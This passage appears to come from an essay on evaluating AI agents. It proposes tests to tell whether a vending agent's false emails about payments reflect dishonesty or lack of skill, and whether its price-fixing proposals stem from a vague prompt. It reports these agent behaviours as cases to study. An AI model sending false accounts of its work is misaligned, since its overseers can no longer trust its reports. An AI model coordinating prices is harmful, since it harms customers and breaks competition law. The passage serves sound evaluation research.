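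Testing the necessary skill separately helps establish what an agent could have done. Yadav and colleagues did this when software took over one side of the exchange. A similar test for the vending agent would give it the ledger and ask whether a certain payment went through. If it often answered wrongly even with the ledger, its false emails would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

Instructions matter most for price-fixing. The proposal itself leaves little doubt that the agent meant to coordinate prices. But its only instruction was to run the business profitably, and higher prices could serve that goal. The harm falls on customers, so this may not be an agency problem between the agent and the business, unless the owner would object to breaking competition law. A researcher could add a ban on price agreements to the prompt. If the proposals stopped, the original prompt had left out a limit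 that the agent would follow. If they continued even though the agent could state the rule correctly when asked, neither ignorance of the rule nor a vague prompt would explain them.
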